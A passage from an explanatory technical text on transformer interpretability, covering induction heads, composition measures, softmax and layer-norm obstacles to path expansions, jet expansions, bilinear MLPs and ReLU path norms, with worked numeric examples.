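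Elhage and colleagues checked that real induction heads fit this account. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, the heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or to the start of the text if there was no earlier occurrence. In every induction head, the eigenvalues were strongly positive both for the OV table, which suggests copying, and for the table $W$ in the previous-token term, which suggests matching. The heads had been chosen because their previous-token term was large, but a large term could also have had negative eigenvalues.

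Some induction heads also use an earlier head on the query side. If that head is a previous-token head and the key side uses a head that looks two tokens back, the score includes a term that compares the token before the current one with the token two before the source. In the example, both are "quick". With this extra term, the induction head can distinguish "brown" after "quick" from "brown" after other words.

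In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens using the text before and after them, induction can't work unless an earlier head contributes to both the query and the key. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so the embedding can't determine what the induction head should match. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) converted six small attention-only models of this kind to run without layer normalization, then split their induction heads' scores into terms according to what supplied the query and the key. In the largest term, the same first-layer head always supplied both. This head writes the neighbouring token at both the masked position and the source position, and the induction head matches the two. Some induction heads use the left neighbour and others use the right. The largest terms added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other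 term added less than 2.4.

### Measuring which heads compose

A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 pairs of heads that could compose, each in three ways. To find the pairs that matter, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

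where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For Q-composition one transposes $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for V-composition one replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The measure is zero if the second head reads nothing from the directions the first head writes to. Random matrices overlap a little too, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape.

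In their two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, and only with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. Most heads seemed not to compose at all. After publication, however, they found a bug in a library they had written for this kind of calculation. It changed the order of matrices in a product to save time. This is harmless for some quantities, since $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace and the same nonzero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ. With

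$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

$AB$ has norm 1 while $BA$ is zero.

The faulty calculation effectively measured whether a second-layer head builds its query from the same subspace that the first-layer head writes to. An induction head should do this with the previous-token head, so the diagram showed induction very clearly but hid most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads are therefore more complicated than the minimal circuit described above.

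The measure has problems even when the code is right. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* applies it to another two-layer attention-only model, which has two clear previous-token heads. Only one of them has a high K-composition score with the main induction head, and many unrelated pairs also get fairly high scores. One reason is that the norm gives most weight to the few directions in which the matrices stretch vectors most. The paper's alternative ignores the stretching and measures only how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace the other reads from. Both previous-token heads stand out by this measure, and all other pairs score low. Both measures use only the weights, so a high value means that one head can influence another, but not that it does on a given text.

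### Splitting scores by feature

In a large model, the terms for pairs of heads are too numerous to read, and what a single head writes often has no obvious meaning. Several recent methods therefore split the stream into features instead, which are directions that stand for something recognizable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few of them. If feature $a$ has strength $z_a$ and direction $f_a$ at the query position, and feature $b$ has strength $z'_b$ and direction $f_b$ at the key position, the score becomes

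$$\sum_{a,b} z_a\, z'_b\; f_a^\top W_{QK}\, f_b$$

plus terms for constants and for the part of the stream that the features fail to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions.

They found a form of the induction term in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". One important feature pair has a "Mary" feature on the query side and a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. A second pair has the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on both sides. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt feature, contribute little. Two separate matches thus raise the attention score for "Sue", one based on the exact word and one on the kind of name.

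*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in the same model that performs induction on rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features is one for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The only difference from the term $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ is that the head matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens.

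Features can also explain attention that seems senseless from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a", and that the later head, which tends to link places that don't belong together, was responding to them. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This is K-composition again, but the earlier head moves a topic instead of the previous token.

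One can also split the weights instead of the stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Each attention score is then a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. Because the model uses rotary embeddings, a pair's contribution can depend on the distance between the two tokens.

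One pair in the second layer contributes strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its contribution, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly. So although the model has a standard previous-token head, the mechanism behind it is spread over several heads, and an expansion with one term for each head would split it across several terms.

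### Why the expansion stops at the softmax

All these sums explain scores, but a head's output depends on its attention weights. Softmax calculates them as

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}.$$

If the score $s_{ij}$ is a sum of terms, then $e^{s_{ij}}$ is a product with one factor for each term. The softmax denominator also contains the scores of all the other positions. The attention weight therefore doesn't split into a sum the way the score does.

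A large term may have no effect on the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and adding the same amount at every position leaves those differences unchanged. In the small example above, the scores of 2.0 and 2.5 give attention weights of 0.38 and 0.62. The two terms with the first head on the key side together add 1.5 to each score, which is more than half of each. Without them, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.0, but the weights would be the same.

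Terms that do matter still have no fixed share of the weight. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens. The second token has a score of 0, and the score of the first consists of two terms of 2 each:

| Terms included | Score of first token | Attention weight on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |

Whichever term we include first raises the weight by 0.38, and the other then adds only 0.10. Because the two terms are identical, we have no basis for assigning the larger increase to either one. The increases also depend on the competing token's score. If that score were 4 instead of 0, the second term would raise the weight from 0.12 to 0.50. Each term does have a fixed effect on the logarithm of the ratio between two weights, because $\log(A_{ij}/A_{in}) = s_{ij} - s_{in}$. But the head multiplies its values by the weights themselves,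 so we can't insert the score expansion into the logit expansion to get a single sum over paths.

Gradient methods, which measure importance by the effect of a very small change, can also give misleading results where the softmax is flat. When a head already gives a token 98% of its attention, slightly lowering that token's score makes hardly any difference. Elhage and colleagues warn that a gradient method may therefore assign little importance to "brown" in the induction example, even though the head attends to "fox" only because of it.

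Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with the problem by working with the attention weight directly. They split the scores into signals from earlier components and estimate how much each signal affects the weight. They then remove the signals one by one, starting with the most important and recalculating the softmax over all positions each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. They treat the removed signals as the explanation. An earlier method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, found much larger circuits. On a name-completion task in Gemma-2 2B, its circuits averaged 688 components, compared with 87 for the new method. Franco and colleagues also defined the signals more narrowly, so the better treatment of the softmax accounts for only part of the reduction.

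Because positions compete for attention, a head can implement logic that isn't visible in any single score. For example, it can implement the rule "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Luger and colleagues note that their analysis would miss such a rule because it examines one pair of positions at a time.

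## Paths through MLP layers and layer normalization

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the softmax out of the logit expansion. The MLP layers are harder to avoid because the paths run through them. Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so probably less than a third of the parameters can be understood without considering the MLPs.

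### Why the expansion can't simply continue

Take a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP. Without normalization, the final stream is

$$x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{MLP}\big(x + \text{Attn}(x)\big).$$

It is tempting to multiply this out like $(1+a)(1+b)$ and write

$$x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{MLP}(x) + \text{MLP}\big(\text{Attn}(x)\big),$$

with one term for each path. But this is wrong because the MLP isn't linear. To put the earlier ReLU example into a whole model, suppose the stream is the single number 3, attention adds −2, and the MLP is one ReLU neuron with weights of 1. The model's output is $3 - 2 + \text{ReLU}(1) = 2$. The four supposed path terms are 3, −2, 3 and 0, which add up to 4.

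We can still draw the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of each component it visits. The tree is useful for experiments that send different inputs down different paths, but the output isn't a sum over those paths.

The four main ways to deal with this are to end the expansion at the MLP's input, to treat the MLP as a single unit, to freeze its nonlinearity on one input, and to accept an approximation and track the error.

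### Ending the expansion at a neuron's input

With frozen attention patterns, everything before the MLP's nonlinear function is linear, including its first matrix, here called $W_{\text{in}}$. For the first layer, and again without biases and normalization, Elhage and colleagues write the neurons' inputs as

$$a_{\text{pre}} = \text{Id} \otimes W_{\text{in}} W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_{\text{in}} W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

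This is the one-layer logit expansion with $W_{\text{in}}$ in place of the unembedding. Each table has one row per neuron instead of one per possible next token. The first table gives the effect of the current token on each neuron, and the others each give the effect of a token that a particular head attends to. In GPT-2 Small, whose MLPs have 3,072 neurons, the first layer has 13 such tables with about 154 million entries each.

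Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolutional network, the classic design for images. An MLP neuron here has a separate set of weights for each head, just as a convolutional neuron has a separate set for each relative position. If every head always attended to a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, the two would be identical.

The step after a neuron's activation is linear too. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is the MLP's second matrix, then in the last layer $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ gives each neuron's effect on every logit. We can therefore describe exactly what contributes to a neuron's input and what its output does, with only the function $\sigma$ in between. In the small example, the neuron's input of 1 splits exactly into 3 from the embedding and −2 from attention, but its output of 1 can't be split the same way.

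In deeper models, paths can also run from the neurons of one MLP to those of another. These paths start or end at neurons instead of tokens, so they are interpretable only if the neurons are. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting neurons. The main exception was neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Attribution graphs, such as those in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this problem by using features instead of neurons.

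### Keeping the MLP as a single node

We can also treat an MLP's output as a new starting point for paths, without decomposing the MLP itself. If $m_j$ is the vector that an MLP writes at position $j$, a later head $h$ moves it to position $i$ as it would an embedding, and the path contributes $A^h_{ij}\,W_U W_{OV}^h m_j$ to the logits at position $i$. If we freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales, the logits are exactly the sum of the contributions from all paths that start at an embedding, an MLP output or a bias. In the small example, the terms are 3, −2 and 1.

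But a path that starts at an MLP doesn't trace the MLP's output back to the input tokens. If an MLP in layer 9 raises the logit of "mat", the expansion can show which later heads carried its output, but not whether "cat" or "sat" caused that output. Finding out requires an intervention, such as changing only what the MLP receives from one head.

### Freezing the nonlinearity on one input

We can also treat the MLP like the attention pattern, by recording its nonlinear part on one run and holding it fixed. This is simplest for ReLU, where we only need to record which neurons have a positive input.

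Many newer models use smoother functions, such as $\text{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(z)$, where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. If the neuron in the small example used Swish, its input of 1 would give an output of 0.73. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.73, the embedding contributes $3 \times 0.73 = 2.19$ and attention contributes $-2 \times 0.73 = -1.46$, which again add up to 0.73. But the split is only valid for this input. Without the −2 from attention, the frozen neuron would output 2.19, but the actual neuron would output 2.86.

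Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this to complete language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Golden froze the attention weights, the normalization scales and the nonlinear factors in the MLPs. The vector from which the model predicts the next token then becomes a sum with one matrix for each input token:

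$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i .$$

In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum matched the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The ordinary matrix of derivatives didn't reproduce the output, because it also includes the effect of changes in the frozen quantities. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", a few directions dominated each matrix. Decoded into tokens, the main output directions gave candidates such as "most" and "one", and the input directions gave words from the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin".

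Golden's matrices add up all the paths from a token. One can separate the paths by multiplying out the frozen layers as before, but an MLP's frozen factors differ from position to position, so it acts as a different matrix at each one. A path's weights therefore no longer combine into a single $A \otimes W$, and the path needs separate terms for the different positions it visits. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that stores the frozen model as one array linking every entry at every position to every other. For GPT-2 Small and a text of 1,024 tokens, this array would have over 600 billion entries.

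The split also depends on what one chooses to freeze. Llama's MLPs use SwiGLU, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot Zx$. Golden freezes the first factor and leaves the second free. One could instead freeze $Zx$ and the sigmoid inside Swish. The contributions add up exactly to the output under either choice, but each token's contribution would differ, so there is no single correct way to divide the output.

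### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, split the nonlinear layers approximately and collect the error in a remainder. Their method builds on the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a base point $x_0$ from its value and derivatives there. A $k$-jet is the series cut off after the $k$-th derivative:

$$J^k f(x_0)(x) = f(x_0) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\, D^j f(x_0)\,(x-x_0)^{\otimes j}.$$

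Here $D^j f$ is the $j$-th derivative. A jet of order zero is the constant $f(x_0)$, and one of order one adds the slope. (This order is separate from the order of a path, which counts attention heads.)

Suppose a layer $f$ reads the sum $x_1 + x_2$. Chen and colleagues use each part as a base point, estimate the layer's output for the whole sum from there, and take a weighted average:

$$f(x_1 + x_2) \approx w_1\, J^k f(x_1)(x_1+x_2) + w_2\, J^k f(x_2)(x_1+x_2), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1 .$$

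The reason is simple. Since the weights sum to one, $f(x)$ equals $w_1 f(x) + w_2 f(x)$, and we can approximate each copy from a different base point. With more parts, each gets its own base point and weight. For the ReLU neuron with inputs 3 and −2, whose true output is 1, equal weights give:

| Jet order | Estimate from 3 | Estimate from −2 | Average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
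| 1 | 3 + 1 × (1 − 3) = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The remainder is the true output minus the sum of the terms, so adding it back gives the model's exact output, however poor the approximation. Including higher-order terms does not necessarily shrink the remainder. A Taylor series is most reliable near its base point, here $x_1$, and the full sum is far from $x_1$ when $x_2$ is large. In this example, the second and higher derivatives are zero, so the remainder stays at 0.5.

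Chen and colleagues also show that first-order jets can be exact for ReLU if the weights may depend on the input. Networks in which ReLU is the only nonlinearity therefore have exact first-order expansions. In this example, all the weight goes to the estimate from 3, which is on the same side of zero as the total. But this doesn't isolate the effect of the 3. The estimate also includes the −2, because it evaluates the linear approximation around 3 at the total. The path based on −2 gets no weight, even though the −2 lowered the output from 3 to 1. A jet path of order one or higher is centred on one route but can still depend on the others.

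Chen and colleagues repeat the split layer by layer to get complete paths. In a network with two layers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, the stream after the first is $x_0 + x_1$, where $x_0$ is the embedding and $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$. They split $\gamma_2(x_0+x_1)$ into a term based on $x_0$ and one based on $x_1$. Together with $x_0$ and $x_1$, these make four terms, which become the base points for splitting the final normalization and unembedding. The four resulting paths go through neither layer, $\gamma_1$ alone, $\gamma_2$ alone, and both, like the four terms in the expansion of $(1+a)(1+b)$. If all the layers are linear, jets of order one or higher leave no remainder, and the method reduces to the exact expansion.

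### The logit lens as a jet

The logit lens, an older method introduced by nostalgebraist, applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer $\ell$. It shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this is a zeroth-order jet with $h_\ell$ as its only base point. It approximates the decoder's output for the final stream by its output for $h_\ell$, and the remainder contains all of the later layers' changes to the output.

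The jet lens has two extensions. The iterative jet lens keeps the same base point but uses a higher order. The joint jet lens uses every layer's output as a base point and gives each one a weight, which can be chosen separately for each input to make the remainder small.

Chen and colleagues tested both on GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. The cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's, averaged over 100 sentences, was often between 0.85 and 1. In one example, a first-order joint lens on GPT-Neo reached a similarity of 0.993 for the text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer" and matched the model's top prediction at all eight positions. Not every path was readable, though, and at four of the positions the top token for block 4 was the word fragment "impover".

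Cosine similarity is also a weak test for logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, but it can push the similarity towards 1. The logits (101, 100) and (100, 101) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but their top tokens differ. The matching top predictions are therefore better evidence than the cosine similarity of 0.993.

### Reading n-gram tables from the weights

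Jets also let one extract tables of token statistics from a model with MLPs without running it on any text. For bigrams, Chen and colleagues use the direct path and the paths that go through one MLP but no attention head. With zeroth-order jets, the MLP on such a path receives only the token's embedding, without the output of any other component. Each path takes a single token as input, so one can run it on the entire vocabulary and record the logits of every possible next token. For three-token statistics, they run paths through one attention layer on pairs of tokens.

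Some MLPs seemed to specialize in word endings. In Llama-2-7B, the tables linked MLPs 6 and 18 to "-ing", and removing them lowered the relevant logit by 14.61 and 9.69 respectively. In OLMo-7B, MLP 3 also promoted "-ing", but removing it lowered the logit by only 0.58. Removing an MLP cuts every path through it, so even the large drops don't show that the path in the table was responsible.

The evidence for attention heads is weaker. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports heads in OLMo-7B's first layer that seemed to have clear roles, such as completing "for use purposes". Removing four of these heads lowered the logits of the example phrases by between 0.0001 and 0.157. These heads could look meaningful in a table but have almost no effect on the model's predictions.

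The tables may be more useful for comparing models. During OLMo-7B's training, the top bigrams changed from nonsense to ordinary phrases such as "at least", and the top ten had settled by about step 200,000 of 555,000. The loss improved only slightly after the first 50,000 steps, but the wider list of bigrams kept approaching its final state. In versions of Llama-2-7B trained further on code, the list included programming terms such as "**kwargs".

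Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which Meta trained further with human feedback. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic text, the score fell from 21.25 to 0. But the total probability of a list of toxic bigrams fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. They concluded that the training mostly hid the toxic knowledge instead of removing it.

The bigram result alone is weak support for this, because the paths leave out attention. If the chat model learned to avoid toxic text by recognizing the context, the bigram tables would not show it. Chen and colleagues expect the remainder to be large here, since a model does far more than predict each token from the one before. Their prompt tests are stronger evidence. With the most toxic prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

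Another way to approximate an MLP is to fit one polynomial to its behaviour over a range of inputs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best fit when the inputs follow a normal distribution. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variation in the outputs. This doesn't show that they would fit the much larger MLPs of a language model as well, or that errors would stay small over many layers.

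### The scale that all paths share

Layer normalization poses a milder problem than the MLP. If the stream is a sum of path contributions $c_p$, then

$$\text{LN}\Big(\sum_p c_p\Big) = \sum_p \frac{c_p - \text{mean}(c_p)}{s} \odot g + b,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the learned scale and shift, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole stream. Each path has its own term, but all of them share the divisor $s$. Changing one path therefore changes the terms of all the others.

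For example, suppose one path writes $(3, -3)$ and another writes $(1, -1)$. Their sum, $(4, -4)$, has a standard deviation of 4, so normalization turns it into $(1, -1)$. The first path contributes $(0.75, -0.75)$ of this and the second contributes $(0.25, -0.25)$. Removing the second path lowers the standard deviation to 3, so the output is still $(1, -1)$, even though that path contributed a quarter of it.

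Elhage and colleagues treat the divisor as a weight on each path, which is possible because multiplying by a number commutes with every linear step. A path through several layers has a divisor from each of them, so it is hard to compare the importance of paths that go through different layers.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from holding the divisor fixed. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated its direct contribution to the correct token's logit using the recorded divisor. They then calculated the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the normalization. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two results differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. So an expansion with a frozen divisor can give a poor estimate of the effect of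 removing a head.

### Removing layer normalization

Baroni and colleagues also showed that GPT-2 can work without this nonlinearity. They replaced the changing divisor with a constant, which makes normalization linear. Replacing all the divisors at once would have broken the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement. They also added a training penalty that kept the stream's standard deviation similar across positions. The process took from 300 steps for the smallest model to 800 for the largest.

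The table gives the loss on text from the Pile, a large text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that don't occur in the training data. Lower is better. The middle column is a control with the same amount of extra training but ordinary normalization.

| Model | Original | Extra training, normalization kept | Extra training, normalization linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
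| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the original models, so the typical probability of the correct token was roughly 2 to 9% lower. Training for longer didn't close the gap to the control models. In the small model without the nonlinearity, the two ways of measuring a head's direct effect agreed exactly.

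On the unfiltered Pile, however, GPT-2 XL's average loss rose from 2.44 to 130.2. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, so the increase came from a few sequences on which the model was extremely confident and wrong. All the modified models were overconfident to some degree.

GPT-2 uses layer normalization to control its confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP write large vectors that affect all logits almost equally. This barely changes the probabilities directly, but it increases the normalization divisor, which shrinks the other contributions and makes the model less certain. Removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium increased its loss, while removing them from a version of the model with linear normalization had no effect. A path expansion that treats the divisor as fixed would miss most of these neurons' effect.

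The modified models also don't perfectly match the originals. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Making normalization linear did not improve attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a signal. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the method's errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities.

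### Bilinear MLPs

One can also train a model whose MLPs expand exactly. A bilinear MLP leaves the Swish function out of SwiGLU and computes $P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big)$, where $P$ is an output matrix. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write each entry of the product as

$$(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top B_a\, x, \qquad B_a = w_a v_a^\top,$$

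where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of $W$ and $V$. This has the same form as an attention score. If $x$ is a sum of path contributions, it multiplies out into one term for each pair of paths:

$$x^\top B_a\, x = \sum_{p,q} c_p^\top B_a\, c_q .$$

With inputs of 3 and −2 and all weights equal to 1, the output is $(3-2)^2 = 9 - 6 - 6 + 4 = 1$. The 9 and the 4 each come from a single input, and each −6 is the product of the two. The expansion holds for every input, without frozen values or a remainder, but some of its terms belong to pairs of paths.

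Pearce and colleagues simplify each output further by finding the input directions that matter most to it. In image classifiers, a few directions preserved almost all of the accuracy. In a small language model, they found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". Bilinear MLPs reached the same loss as SwiGLU with the same training time, and did slightly worse with the same amount of data.

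Attention and normalization still need changes before the whole model becomes a polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) replaces the softmax pattern with the product of two score matrices. Each score matrix is quadratic in the input and the values are linear, so each attention layer is a polynomial of degree five. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that language models of this general kind with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more training data to match the loss of a standard design. Allowing for caveats in the comparison, it estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

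The obstacle is the number of terms, which grows rapidly with each MLP. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that two bilinear MLPs in a row give polynomials of degree up to four, and each further MLP can double the degree. If 13 contributions enter the first MLP, it produces 169 terms. With no attention layer in between, the second MLP receives the original 13 contributions plus these 169 terms, 182 in total, and produces 33,124 terms. Leaving out the higher-degree terms can hurt performance. In the same paper, a ten-layer model whose later MLPs could build only on the original inputs failed to learn a cubic function from examples in its prompt, while an unrestricted model did much better.

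Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the full polynomial by working through the layers one at a time. This lets them calculate from the weights alone how similar two models are. They tested the method on an image classifier they had trained to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a "9". It detected the change and traced it to that digit, while comparing the models' outputs on ordinary pictures missed it. The method gives the similarity of whole models or single outputs, but it doesn't list the separate terms. A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* warns that examining the terms order by order would fail because their number grows exponentially. According to the commenter, the AI safety organization Redwood Research ran into this problem in 2022 when it tried to split ordinary networks this way.

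## ReLU networks as sums over active paths, and the path norm

If we know which units in a network with only linear steps and ReLUs have a positive input, we can write the output exactly as a sum over paths. Researchers have studied such paths since at least 2015, six years before the path expansion of transformers. These paths are finer than the ones described so far because they go through single hidden units and weights instead of whole heads and layers.

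### The formula

ReLU multiplies its input by a gate: $\text{ReLU}(z) = z \cdot g$, where $g$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Let $u_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. Then

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g_j(x) \sum_i u_{ji}\, x_i = \sum_{i,j} x_i \cdot u_{ji} v_j \cdot g_j(x).$$

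Each pair of an input and a hidden unit is a path with its own term. Every further hidden layer adds one weight and one gate to each path, so for any depth

$$f(x) = \sum_p x_{s(p)} \Big(\prod_{e \in p} w_e\Big)\Big(\prod_{h \in p} g_h(x)\Big),$$

where $s(p)$ is the input coordinate at which path $p$ starts, $e$ runs over its weights and $h$ over its hidden units. The product of the gates is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise. A path whose units are all on is an active path, and only active paths contribute.

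The ReLU neuron from the previous section had inputs of 3 and −2 and an output of 1. Its gate is on, so its two paths contribute 3 and −2, which add up to the output. With inputs of 2 and −3, the gate is off and both paths contribute zero, although the 2 alone would have switched the neuron on. Because paths share gates, a change on one path can switch off a unit and remove every other path through it.

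Biases add paths that start at a hidden unit, with the unit's bias in place of an input. Equivalently, each bias can be treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) illustrate this with the single neuron $u\,\text{ReLU}(vx + w)$. It has a path from $x$ with weight product $uv$ and a path from the constant 1 with weight product $uw$.

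*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula for a much wider class of ReLU networks, including ones with skip connections and max pooling. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, so a path through it is active only if it arrives by that input. The proof goes through the units in order from input to output. If the formula holds for all of a unit's inputs, multiplying by the unit's weights and gate shows that it holds for the unit too.

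### Gates and frozen attention patterns

After training, the weight products are the same for every input and only the gates change, just as only the attention patterns change in the expansion of an attention-only transformer. A gate keeps its value until the unit's input crosses zero, so the formula with frozen gates is also exact for all sufficiently similar inputs, unless a unit's input is exactly zero. Summing the weight products of the active paths from one input coordinate gives the network's slope in that coordinate. Attention weights, by contrast, shift with almost any change in the input, so a transformer with frozen patterns is exact only for the text on which we recorded them.

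Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, investigated how much of what a network learns is in its gates. For each path, they multiply the input coordinate by the path's gates, and collect the results in a vector $\phi(x)$. The weight products form a second vector, and the network's output is the dot product of the two. The neural path kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing their first vectors:

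$$\langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle = \langle x, x' \rangle \cdot \Lambda(x, x').$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the number of paths from any one input coordinate that are active for both inputs. In a fully connected network, $\Lambda$ is the product of the number of units in each hidden layer that are active for both inputs. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 1), whose dot product is 5. If they share two active units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, the kernel is $5 \times 2 \times 1 = 10$. If they share none in some layer, the kernel is zero, however similar the inputs are.

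Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that this kernel governs training in an idealized case. They hold the gates fixed, start from random weights that are independent of the gates, and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another, then becomes a constant multiple of the neural path kernel.

They also tested ordinary finite networks. One network, with frozen weights, set the gates for each input, and a second network used those gates while learning its own weights from scratch. The table gives some of the test accuracies in percent.

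| Network and data | Gates from a random network | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.14 |
| Convolutional, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 58.92 | 63.06 | 67.02 |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.09 | 79.68 | 80.32 |

In the last row, gates from a trained network recovered nearly all of the accuracy, while gates taken after 10 epochs of training gave only about 72%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information in a trained network is in its gates. The middle row is weaker evidence, since trained gates closed only about half of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network. The second network was also trained on the correct labels, so its accuracy does not come from the gates alone.

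### The path norm

The path norm measures the size of a network by adding up the absolute values of all its weight products:

$$\lVert w \rVert_{\text{path}} = \sum_p \prod_{e \in p} |w_e|.$$

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced the path norm in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. They reasoned that large weights coming into a unit hardly matter if only weak paths lead from that unit to the output. More generally, one can raise each absolute product to a power $q$, add the results, and take the $q$-th root. Here "path norm" means the version with $q = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

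For $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the two hidden units have incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 3, respectively. The weight products along the two paths are 2 and −3, so the path norm is $|2| + |-3| = 5$.

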